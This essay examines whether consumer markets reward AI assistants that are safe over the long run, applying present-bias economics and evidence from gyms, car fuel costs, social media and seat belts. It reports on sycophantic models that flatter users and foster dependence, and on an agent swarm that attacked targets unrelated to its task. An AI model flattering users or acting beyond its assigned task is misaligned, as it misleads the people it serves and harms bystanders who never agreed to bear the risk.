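# Whether consumer markets reward AI systems that are safe over the long term

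## What it would mean for consumers to reward safe AI

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions, drafts text, writes code and gives advice in conversation. Several companies compete to supply assistants to the public, and most people choose one without an adviser, often from among free versions. Economists start by expecting that in such a market, a seller whose product serves buyers better will gain customers, and rivals will have to match it or lose theirs. If buyers want safety, competition should make assistants safer without anyone requiring it.

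In the talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, the philosopher Amanda Askell names market incentives, liability law and regulation as the standard reasons companies make safe products. Where gaps in information or other factors weaken those incentives, she argues, competitive pressure can push spending on safety below the level best for society. Consumer choice is one of the market incentives, and it bears most directly on harms that buyers notice, care about when choosing a product, and suffer themselves, but much of the harm people fear from AI would come later or fall on others.

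### Rewards and harms

A market rewards a safe assistant when safety earns its maker something that a less safe assistant would not have earned. The maker may win more users, retain more of them, or charge more. The higher price may come partly from a reputation premium, the extra that buyers will pay only as long as they believe the product is good. Retention, the rate at which users come back, is hard to interpret because a person who can no longer write a difficult letter unaided returns to the assistant whenever one is due, and the company's figures do not distinguish that person from a satisfied customer.

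Long-run harm is harm to users or others that results from using an AI system and appears well after the choice to use it. An example is a trainee programmer who lets an assistant write every function, works quickly at first, and two years later cannot debug a program alone. Dependence can also build gradually, as when someone talks to an assistant every evening and stops calling friends. A wrong train time does not count, because users notice the error when they miss the train and can change assistants that afternoon.

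Flattery can harm people by influencing their later decisions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Someone who is told by a model that he was entirely right in a family quarrel, and therefore never apologises, may suffer the consequences for years. In the paper's experiments, even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

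Other harms reach people who never chose the product. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. The most extreme harms would affect everyone. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

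### How economists describe a choice with a delayed cost

Economists usually model impatience with one number, the constant discount factor δ (delta). A benefit one period away counts for δ times its full value, a benefit two periods away for δ², and so on. A person who discounts this way never changes her mind just because a date has come closer.

Real people do change their minds. The economists O’Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the job off and accept the extra hour. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such preferences present-biased, and they capture them with a second number, β (beta), which multiplies everything later than now:

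U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost felt now, u₁ is the one felt a period later, and U is the value of the whole stream at the moment of choosing. If β is 1, there is no bias, only steady discounting. If β is 0.7, everything after the present moment loses 30 percent of its weight, and this loss is the same however long the delay.

In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) use a calculation to argue against using a smaller δ to explain noticeable impatience over short delays. Suppose someone cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Under steady discounting, that small preference compounds every day, so a day one year away would count for 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and today would matter roughly 40 times as much as the same day next year. Nobody is that impatient. Noticeable impatience over short delays therefore points to β, though how far β lies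 below 1 has to be measured, and estimates of discounting vary with the context.

This kind of discounting depends on when people experience a cost or benefit, not on when they pay. Buying a product usually means giving up some later consumption, so O'Donoghue and Rabin think it most natural to treat the price as a future cost, whenever the money leaves the account. On this view, a present-biased subscriber underweights the monthly fee as well as any later harm.

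People also differ in how well they foresee their own behaviour. A naive user believes she will behave tomorrow as she now wants to. A sophisticated user knows she will be just as tempted tomorrow, and may pay for something that limits her later choices. Many people are probably partly naive, in that they know about the bias but underestimate it. Awareness does not always protect people. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of a reward that a person can take only once, a sophisticated person who expects to give in later sees less point in waiting, and may take the reward even sooner than a naive person would.

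### Two assistants

Suppose two assistants have the same price. Assistant A gives its user 10 units of benefit now but causes 5 units of harm later. It might write the user's whole essay, or tell him what he hopes to hear. Assistant B gives 6 units of benefit now and causes no harm later. If δ is 1, there is no steady discounting, and B is better over the whole period, with a net benefit of 6 units compared with 5 for A.

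Judging B to be better requires a criterion, because the user's preferences at different times conflict. O'Donoghue and Rabin propose long-run utility, which values the stream with β set to 1, as the person would well in advance. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion.

| User | Value of A when choosing | Value of B when choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias, sees the full cost, bears it | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | B |
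| β = 0.7, sees the full cost, bears it | 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 | 6 | A |
| β = 1, sees half the cost, bears it | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 6 | A |
| β = 1, sees the full cost, strangers bear it | 10 − 0 = 10 | 6 | A |

A present-biased user, who weights later losses by β, chooses A when 10 − 5β is greater than 6, that is, when β is below 0.8. If β is 0.7, he counts only 3.5 of the 5 units he will later lose. The 1.5 units he ignores are an internality, a cost that people impose on their later selves and neglect when choosing. To win this user, the maker of B would have to add half a unit of present benefit. An unbiased user would give up as much as one unit to have B.

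The user's choice depends on when he makes it. When the same user plans today which assistant to use next week, both the benefit and the cost lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally. A is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and B is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so he picks B. When next week comes, he opens A. The switch surprises him each time if he is naive. If he is sophisticated, he expects it and would value a tool that locked him into B.

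The loss is clearer if he faces the choice on two successive days and each use of A leaves him 5 worse off the day after. Judged on the first morning, using A on both days is worth 10 + 0.7 × (5 − 5) = 10, while using B on both days is worth 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2. So even on that morning, when A tempts him and has not yet done him any harm, he would prefer a rule of always using B to one of always using A. But on each day taken singly, A is worth 6.5 to him and B only 6, so he uses A both days, and a company watching his behaviour would see a loyal user of A.

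**Ignorance** can lead even a perfectly patient user (β = 1) to pick A. If she sees only half of the later cost, she values A at 7.5 and picks it, though she would have picked B had she known the full cost. Any user who sees less than four fifths of the cost also picks A.

Experience corrects some mistakes of this kind. A diner who dislikes a restaurant does not go back. But buyers cannot judge the quality of some products, called credence goods, even after using them, and long-run harm from an assistant can easily be this hard to judge. The user who followed poor advice about a quarrel never sees how the friendship would have gone otherwise, and the trainee never sees how well she would program if she had learned unaided. The maker of B therefore cannot easily show buyers the 5 units they avoid losing by choosing it. Users can also overestimate the harm and avoid A more firmly than they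 have reason to.

Ignorance and present bias can look identical from the outside. A fully informed user with β at 0.5 values A at 7.5, and so does a patient user who sees only half the cost. They need different help, because the biased user learns nothing new from a warning and the uninformed user has no reason to want a tool that restrains her. The effects of the two weaknesses also multiply. A user with β at 0.9 who sees the full cost chooses B, as does a patient user who sees 85 percent of it. A user with both weaknesses gives the later cost a weight of 0.765 (0.9 × 0.85), which is below the threshold, and so chooses A.

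**Externality.** In the final case, the cost of 5 falls on strangers. This is an externality, a cost borne by people other than the buyer and the seller. A user who is patient, fully informed and interested only in his own benefit compares 10 with 6 and chooses A, which is the right choice for him. Better information about the harm to others would lead him to choose B only if he gave a stranger's loss more than four fifths of the weight he gives his own.

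Even a conscientious buyer may have little reason to switch to a safer AI system. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who has written a free-market textbook, illustrates the problem with a noisy bakery. Customers might all prefer a town with quiet bakeries, but a bakery that spends nothing on reducing noise can sell cheaper bread, and one customer's purchase doesn't noticeably change the noise. So each customer buys the cheaper loaf. A handful of neighbours can bargain with the baker, but air pollution across a city requires a government, and global pollution requires several governments to agree. The economist considers AI catastrophe harder still to address, because the harm would be global, its timing is uncertain, and politicians do not understand how it would happen.

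The threshold of 0.8 is A's present advantage, 4, divided by its later harm, 5. If B improved to give 9 units now, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and all but the most short-sighted or ill-informed users would choose B. The threshold would also fall to 0.2 if B stayed the same and A's later harm rose to 20. Safety is therefore far easier to sell when users give up little for it now. Because people differ in patience and knowledge, a market that offers both assistants may well split between them.

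### What people in the debate expect

The best-known advocates of the view that safety sells are at Anthropic. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Stanford audience in an interview that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" (McDowell, 2026). She was speaking mainly of business customers, who provide most of the company's revenue. She said they are averse to risk and do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers.

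Her brother Dario Amodei wants to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", and calls the result a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains the mechanism mostly through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He adds that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers", and likens these "market-like forces" to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly, in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), that law and competition push the many suppliers of AI to make their systems behave in "civil, lawful ways that give customers more of what they want". He acknowledges that firms sometimes cheat customers invisibly or pollute,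 but says such cases are rare.

Others expect the market to favour immediate appeal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the sycophancy study, says that "people are drawn to AI that unquestioningly validate". It describes "perverse incentives" for people to rely more on flattering models and for developers to train them. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and that a race for market share among unregulated companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Customers can also push developers to be less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers raised concerns about how often the models refused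 requests.

Others think the answer depends on the harm. Geoff Ralston runs a fund that invests in safety start-ups, and his slogan is "make safety profitable". In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he points to air travel, which billions of passengers trust because decades of work made it safe, and to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that he thinks lets the internet economy grow. But he writes that the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence and surveillance that entrenches authoritarian rule, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and call for public investment and international cooperation.

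The camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Dario Amodei grants that a commercial race to the bottom "is very real" and offers his race to the top as a counterweight. Daniela Amodei said that safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment" until pretty recently, and that the strain between them now comes from time. She recalled that when Anthropic held back a new class of model because it could be used for cyberwarfare, customers agreed that cyber defence mattered but still wanted the model.

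## How strongly people discount the future: laboratory measurements

In the example of the two assistants, a user who knew about the later harm and would suffer it himself chose the safer one only if his β was above 0.8. Economists have estimated β in dozens of experiments, with some estimates above 0.8 and others below it.

### Choices about money

The simplest method asks people to compare payments on different dates. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes a typical version. A subject names the sum today that she would find as good as $50 in a month, then the sum in a month that she would find as good as $50 in two months. Suppose she answers $40 and $45. Both comparisons involve a one-month wait, so δ lowers both answers in the same proportion, but β lowers only the first, because only that comparison involves the present. If each additional dollar is worth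 as much to her as the last, her β is 40 divided by 45, or about 0.89.

A patient person can look biased on this test if they doubt that the experimenter will pay next month, since that doubt is a good reason to accept less today. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by the economists James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, in which subjects preferred a certain early payment to a later one that had an 80 percent chance of arriving. When the chances were 50 percent for the early payment and 40 percent for the later one, which is the same ratio, subjects appeared more patient. Reddinger (2025) notes more generally that any delay leaves room for something to go wrong, so people who prefer certainty will also prefer immediate outcomes.

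The test also goes wrong if an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already getting many. In 2012 Andreoni and Sprenger introduced a method that allows for this, the convex time budget. The subject splits a sum between two dates, and whatever she leaves for the later date earns interest. If m is the sum, r the interest rate, and c₁ and c₂ the payments she takes on the earlier and later dates, her choices must satisfy

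c₁ + c₂/(1 + r) = m

The experimenter then repeats the question with different interest rates and dates. Her response to the interest rate shows how much she minds an uneven split, and her response to a longer wait shows δ. If she takes more on the earlier date when that date is today than when it is weeks away, the difference shows β. Many experimenters also pay half the participation fee on each date, so that a later payment adds no extra trip or trouble for her.

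Even this design has a weakness, because people rarely spend money on the day they receive it. A student who wants to celebrate tonight can pay for the evening from her savings and still choose the larger, later payment. Her choice then reflects the interest rates available to her much more than her patience.

### Choices about work

Augenblick and colleagues measured β with unpleasant work because people can't save or borrow it as they can money. Over seven weeks, their subjects in Berkeley transcribed blurry strings of meaningless Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In the first week they divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, knowing that only one of all these decisions would count. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the pay did not depend on when they worked.

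When choosing in advance, subjects assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned 24.1, about 9 percent fewer, and postponed the rest to the following week. The estimated β for work was 0.89. For the same subjects' choices about cash, which the experimenters handed over on the spot, β was between 0.97 and 0.99.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, found a stronger bias. Their 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on a later date. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of 0.83.

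### Averages across studies

The broadest summary, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), combines 86 studies. It estimates the present-bias parameter β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for work was stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards such as real consumption.

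The figure for money includes a correction for selective reporting, which is researchers' tendency to report the results they expected and leave out others. One sign of it is that imprecise studies report a stronger bias than precise ones. Cheung and colleagues found selective reporting in the studies of money and no evidence of it in the other studies.

The non-monetary average is based on much less evidence than the monetary one. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), only 13 of 81 estimates were non-monetary, and only two of those concerned food. That version estimated β at 0.87 for money after correction and 0.66 for other rewards. Both averages have since moved closer to 1.

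Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles, all made with that one method. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money, and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work. They too found some selective reporting, but in their data it was stronger in the studies of work. Two of their corrections for it give a β for work of 0.90 to 0.93. A third, which extrapolates to what a perfectly precise study would find, gives 0.99, or almost no present bias. With only 24 estimates of work from nine studies, it is hard to say which correction is right. Most experiments point towards some present bias, but its size outside money is much less certain than a reader would conclude from the figure of 0.750 alone.

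### How long the present lasts

A difference of a few hours in when people are paid may explain some of the disagreement about money. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) asked 494 adults from two informal settlements in Nairobi 48 convex time budget questions. Every payment went through M-Pesa, a mobile money service the participants already used, so later payments were as easy to collect as early ones. The stakes were high, with a median total payment more than four times the median daily spending.

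One group received same-day payments around the end of the session, and the other received them by six in the evening, at least four hours later. In the first group, β was between 0.902 and 0.924. In the second, the bias almost disappeared, and participants discounted later payments by less than 1 percent relative to same-day ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that of eight papers using this method with money, including their own, five had or may have had a short delay before the "immediate" payment, which could explain why several found no bias. The Berkeley experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it paid cash on the spot and estimated a β close to 1. However, its subjects' choices shifted about as much as those in Nairobi.

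If people treat no more than the next few hours as the present, an AI assistant's answer counts as immediate because it arrives in seconds, while a harm that starts the same evening already counts as later. Delaying answers by a few hours might remove much of this present bias, but few people would want an assistant that made them wait that long.

### The estimates applied to the two assistants

The table applies these values of β to the earlier example, in which assistant A gives 10 units of benefit now and 5 of harm later, and assistant B gives 6 units of benefit now and no harm.

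| Estimate | β | Value of A when choosing | Value of B when choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, Cheung and colleagues | 0.938 | 5.31 | 6 | B |
| Non-monetary rewards, Cheung and colleagues | 0.750 | 6.25 | 6 | A |
| Immediate money, Balakrishnan and colleagues | 0.902 to 0.924 | 5.49 to 5.38 | 6 | B |
| Work, Augenblick and colleagues | 0.888 | 5.56 | 6 | B |
| Work, Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | 5.85 | 6 | B |

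The user picks the safer assistant if he discounts the future as much as people on average discount money, but not if he discounts it as much as they on average discount other rewards. The non-monetary estimates are the better guide because the units in the example represent benefits and harms as the user feels them. But the confidence interval around 0.750 includes 0.8, and the choice in the example was already close.

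The kind of benefit probably matters too. An assistant that writes a student's essay mainly spares him work, and at the values of β measured for work, he narrowly prefers the safer assistant. Being told he was right all along is more like a treat than a chore avoided, so the lower figure may suit flattery better. This is a guess by analogy, because the experiments measured food, work and health, not praise.

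Individuals also vary widely around the average. In the Berkeley experiment, the individual estimates of β for work had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, about 29 percent of people would fall below 0.8 and choose A. Some of that spread must be measurement error, so the true share is probably smaller. Still, a company doesn't need a majority to make money from A. On the other side, 29 percent of subjects appeared to give the future extra weight when they allocated work.

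### Whether people see their own bias coming

A user who foresaw his present bias could guard against it, and a company could sell him a tool for doing so. Augenblick and Rabin tested this foresight by asking participants to predict how much work they would choose to do on a later date, then comparing the predictions with the choices. They estimate that participants understood no more than 24 percent of their present bias. A β of 0.83 is 0.17 below 1, and 24 percent of 0.17 is about 0.04, so the typical participant expected to behave as if β were at least 0.96.

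Underestimating present bias to the same degree would matter a great deal for a user with a β of 0.75. He would expect to act next week as if his β were 0.94, well above the threshold, so he would see little reason to pay for a tool that held him to B.

People do show some awareness of their present bias when guarding against it is free. Augenblick and colleagues offered subjects a device that raised the chance that their earlier plan would count instead of their later revision. When the device was free, 59 percent wanted it, mainly those whose choices about work had shown present bias. Demand collapsed when subjects had to pay for it.

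Present bias may not be the only reason people abandon their plans. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Gibson and co-authors found that it could not account for all the inconsistency in their experiment, and that optimism fitted the results. They suggest that information about a person's own past choices can reduce procrastination. An AI product could easily provide this, since it usually has a record of what its user asked for, but it would help only users who procrastinate because they mispredict their own behavior.

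### Harm that is decades away

Over decades, steady discounting matters far more than present bias, because it reduces the weight of a harm further with every year of delay. If δ is 0.95 a year, a person with no present bias gives a harm 30 years away 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, of the weight she would give it today. A β of 0.75 lowers this to 16 percent. Removing her present bias would therefore recover only 5 of the 84 percentage points lost to discounting.

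In the example, 5 units of harm in 30 years would weigh slightly more than 1 unit when the user chose, so A would be worth 8.9 to her and B only 6. She would prefer B only if the harm exceeded 18.6 units. Even a much shorter delay would lead her to choose A. At this δ, a user with β at 1 picks A once the harm is more than about four years and four months away, because each unit of harm then weighs less than 0.8.

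A person who discounts the future steeply but consistently has a different kind of problem from present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin's criterion of long-run utility sets β to 1 but leaves δ unchanged, so it does not count her choice as a mistake. She would choose the same way if asked years in advance, and a self-control tool would not help her. Those who think she should care more about her life at 60 have to challenge her values. If the harm falls on other people, her private discount rate does not determine how much that harm should count.

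The annual discount factor of 0.95 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.99 a harm 30 years away keeps 74 percent of its weight, and at 0.90 it keeps 4 percent. Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to the actual value. The money choices in the Berkeley experiment imply annual discount rates of 40 to 140 percent, and even at 40 percent a harm 30 years away would keep only about 1/24,000 of its weight. Anyone who discounted at that rate would never pay into a pension. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few delays and interest rates to estimate the rate precisely.

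### From laboratory tasks to AI products

In the experiments that Imai and colleagues collected, the wait between the two dates was typically about a month. A programmer who loses her skills over two years faces a much longer delay and much higher stakes than someone deciding when to transcribe Greek letters. Applying β equally to every later date is an assumption of the model, and Cheung and colleagues caution in their 2021 paper that combining estimates of β does not test the model against competing ones.

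Laboratory subjects also know exactly what they are trading, because the screen shows them the later payment or the number of tasks. A person choosing an AI assistant sees no such figure for the skills or friendships he might lose. His choice therefore reflects ignorance as well as discounting, while the experiments measure only discounting. For that reason alone, real users may choose the safer product less often than the table implies.

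People in the experiments may also be unusually patient. In their 2021 analysis, Cheung and colleagues found that general adults showed a stronger bias toward the present than university students in choices about money. They also suspect that people who sign up for a session and arrive on time have better self-control than most.

The evidence conflicts on whether people who are patient about one thing are also patient about others. In the Berkeley study, a person's β for money had almost no correlation with their β for work (−0.05). *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) studied 697 low-income high school students in China and found strong present bias for both money and food, with a correlation of 0.60 between them. The measures based on money also predicted the students' behaviour outside the experiment better than those based on food, which counts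 against the view that choices about money reveal only interest rates. If patience does vary from one domain to another, people who save carefully may not take the same care with AI, and only measurements with AI products will show whether they do.

Measured discounting may also depend on a person's state when choosing. Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, randomised that state while keeping the delays the same, and found that inferred time preference could differ by up to 44 percent. People project how they feel now onto the future. Augenblick and Rabin found a similar effect: participants wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they decided just after working than just before. A student who picks an AI assistant at midnight, with an essay due at nine, may look far more short-sighted than he would on a quiet Sunday.

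The most basic objection is that some of these tasks may not measure self-control at all. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave people problems that required similar calculations about money but involved no delay. Their answers showed nearly the same pattern, with steep discounting at first and much gentler discounting later. The pattern was stronger in people who answered inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the problems became more complex. The researchers conclude that people with perfectly steady preferences would still seem to discount unevenly, because valuing delayed payments is hard.

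If that is right, a trusted rating might persuade confused buyers of AI to be more patient, though it would not persuade tempted ones. In Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. The experiments on work are less open to this objection. Subjects in Berkeley chose how to divide the same tasks between the same two weeks on both occasions, so difficulty alone does not explain why they put off more of the work once the first week had arrived.

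## How buyers treated delayed costs and safety in earlier markets

The subjects in those experiments could read the later payment or workload on a screen. Buyers in ordinary markets have to work out later costs and other drawbacks themselves, and sellers may gain when buyers get them wrong. Gyms, cars and social media apps all have drawbacks that come after the choice, and researchers have measured how customers responded.

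### Gym memberships

A gym visit takes effort now and improves health later, so present-biased people exercise less than they planned. DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* examines whether members foresaw this when they signed up. It uses records of every visit made by 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001.

The two more expensive clubs offered newcomers three main options. A monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed itself until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten monthly fees and expired after a year. A pass for ten visits cost $100, so anyone who expected to come fewer than seven times a month would have paid less with passes.

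Members who paid the full monthly fee came an average of 4.4 times a month during their first six months, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money with passes. Over the whole membership, the average loss was $614 of the $1,423 spent.

Some of these members may have knowingly paid the extra $7 a visit to help themselves exercise, since a flat fee makes each visit free at the door and removes one excuse for staying at home. But members may also have overestimated how often they would go. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's survey of 48 people at a California mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while the members in the club records went 4.2 times. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people, but the gap is large.

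Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the front desk. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a member with steady preferences would have put off cancelling for a few days at most. A naive member can put it off for months, because each day he expects to do it tomorrow. They consider this kind of overconfidence the simplest explanation, but concede that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could account for most of the findings.

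Members on annual contracts came just as rarely in their first year, but their contracts then expired, and many infrequent visitors didn't renew. Those who renewed came about six times a month. Over their whole membership, annual members did about as well as they would have done with passes. Monthly members had paid extra for the option to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after a year. With experience, members were much more likely to correct their mistake when they had to decide whether to renew than when the contract continued automatically.

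A club that looked only at its billing records would have counted the absent monthly members as loyal customers. Paid AI assistants usually renew every month too, so their subscriber numbers may include people who would not sign up again. The gym members' loss was also very easy to see, because the fee appeared on every statement and each member knew whether he had been to the gym.

### Fuel costs

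Most of a car's fuel cost comes years after the purchase and falls on the owner, who can estimate it from the official mileage rating. Energy economists have long studied whether buyers take such costs into account. In 1979 the economist Jerry Hausman found that people who bought air conditioners weighed the purchase price against later electricity bills as if they discounted future costs at 15 to 25 percent a year. Many economists took this as a sign of short-sightedness, since people could borrow at lower rates.

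Changes in the price of gasoline allow a more precise test. Suppose two used cars are alike, except that one burns 100 more gallons a year, and both have six years left. If buyers start to expect gasoline to cost a dollar more per gallon, they can expect those extra gallons to cost $100 more a year. At a discount rate of 6 percent, six such payments are worth $492 today, so the less efficient car's price should fall by $492 relative to the other's if buyers count fuel costs in full. If it falls by only $374, they are counting 76 cents of each dollar. This is equivalent to counting fuel costs in full at a discount rate of roughly 15 percent.

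*Are Consumers Myopic?* (Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, 2013) applied this test to sales at about a fifth of US new-car dealerships between 1999 and 2008. When gasoline rose by a dollar a gallon, the price gap between the most and least efficient quarters of used cars widened by $1,945. The same gap for new cars widened by only $354, but the market share of the most efficient quarter rose by 21 percent and that of the least efficient quarter fell by 27 percent.

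To turn these figures into discount rates, Busse and colleagues had to make assumptions about how far people drive, how long cars last and how strongly demand responds to price. Depending on the assumptions, the rates range from −6.8 to 20.9 percent, and most are in single digits. A negative rate would mean that buyers gave future fuel costs more weight than equal costs today. Most of the rates are close to or below the interest rates buyers paid on car loans, and Busse and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of short-sightedness.

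In *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox*, Allcott and Wozny (2012) used 86 million transactions from nearly the same years and found that buyers counted 76 cents of each dollar of fuel cost. This corresponds to a discount rate of just under 15 percent, at the bottom of Hausman's range for air conditioners. The undervaluation came largely from cars 11 to 15 years old, whose prices hardly responded to gasoline prices. Some buyers of these cars may borrow at high rates, which would make heavy discounting sensible. Car prices also took up to six months to respond to news about gasoline prices, which suggests that many buyers were not paying close attention.

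In November 2012, after an audit by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the mileage of 13 car models by one to six miles per gallon. The official ratings changed immediately, without any change to the cars already on dealers' lots. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2019) compared the prices of these models with those of unaffected ones before and after the announcement. Prices of the affected models fell by 1.2 percent, or about $294. At a discount rate of 4 percent, that implies buyers counted only 15 to 38 cents of each dollar of fuel cost.

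Other estimates lie in between. *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?* (Leard, Linn and Zhou, 2023) studied the adoption of fuel-saving technology in new cars, and its estimate was 54 cents, according to Gillingham and colleagues. Busse and colleagues report that another study compared used cars of the same model with different odometer readings and found that prices reflected 80 to 100 percent of the change in fuel costs.

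The kind of information that changed may explain part of the disagreement. Drivers see the price of gasoline every time they fill up, but they have to calculate what a change in a mileage rating means in dollars. Buyers who had read reviews or talked to owners may also have already discounted the Korean ratings, so they would have learned less from the correction. Gillingham and colleagues stress that the announcement was unexpected, but some buyers could still have had doubts beforehand.

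These differences are large enough to change which of the two assistants a user would choose. He would choose B, the harmless one, only if he gave A's later harm more than 80 percent of its full weight. He would do so if he treated that harm the way most of Busse and colleagues' estimates imply buyers treat fuel costs. At Allcott and Wozny's 76 cents on the dollar, he would narrowly choose A, which would be worth 6.2 to him, compared with 6 for B. At the 15 to 38 cents from the mileage scandal, A would be worth between 8.1 and 9.25, well above B's 6.

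Present bias may have little to do with any of these results. If the price of a car also counts as a later cost, as O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest it should, present bias discounts the price and the fuel bills equally and doesn't change how buyers weigh one against the other. Buyers who undervalue fuel costs would then be inattentive or badly informed. Allcott and Wozny write that they cannot separate inattention from mistaken beliefs or short planning horizons with their data, so they prefer the term "undervaluation".

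Buyers who neglected fuel costs mostly hurt themselves. Allcott and Wozny put the climate damage from a gallon of gasoline at 18 cents, about 5 percent of its price at the time. Ignoring a quarter of one's own fuel costs (the internality) was therefore an error several times larger than ignoring that climate damage (the externality). With AI, the externality may be larger, since the gravest harms people fear would fall largely on those who had no part in the purchase.

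### Time on social media

Social media apps are free for most users and rewarding right away, but users may later wish they had spent the time on something else. Many people say they use these apps more than they would like. These reports are weak evidence, because people also say they watch too much television and eat too much cake, and they may not intend to change.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for stronger evidence in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They paid one group to cut their use for a limited period. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to its old level when the payments stopped. It stayed lower, so past use must have caused some of the present use.

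Another intervention let people set limits on their own future screen time. People without self-control problems have no reason to restrict themselves in advance, because they can stop when they want to. Participants who had access to the limits used social media substantially less. Allcott and colleagues also found that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Using a model, they attribute 31 percent of social media use to those problems.

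A company that sells advertising earns revenue from that 31 percent, and a rival that helped people stop earlier would show them fewer advertisements. The rival might not be able to charge for that help instead, since the Berkeley subjects mostly lost interest in their commitment device once they had to pay for it.

People may also keep using a product because everyone else does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real consequences. Economists usually measure the value of a free app by asking how much a person would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off. But a student who leaves alone may miss jokes, plans and invitations, so part of the sum she demands is compensation for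 being left out. When Bursztyn and colleagues took this harm to non-users into account, the value became negative, and some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

A student could give both answers sincerely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose her social life is worth 2 units while she and her friends all use the app, −3 if she alone leaves, and 4 if the app disappears for everyone. She would need 5 units to quit alone, so the usual measure of her benefit from the app would be 5 units. Yet she would be 2 units better off if the app disappeared for everyone. Staying is her best choice given what her friends do, so she is not being short-sighted, and telling her more about the app would not change her decision.

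A competitor cannot easily help her either, because a more considerately designed app would be worth little to her until her friends switched to it, and each of them faces the same problem. This trap differs from the noisy bakery described earlier, where each customer could switch to a quieter shop and lose only the price difference.

### Car safety before regulation

Before the United States passed its federal car safety law in 1966, carmakers could sell safety as one feature among others, and most concluded that the public did not want it.

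In 1949 Nash, a small carmaker, installed seat belts in 40,000 cars, but a year later it found that only 1,000 had been used. *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), a history of seat belt publicity from the University of Illinois Archives, describes customers removing belts "in droves". Many people believed it was better to be thrown out of the car in a crash.

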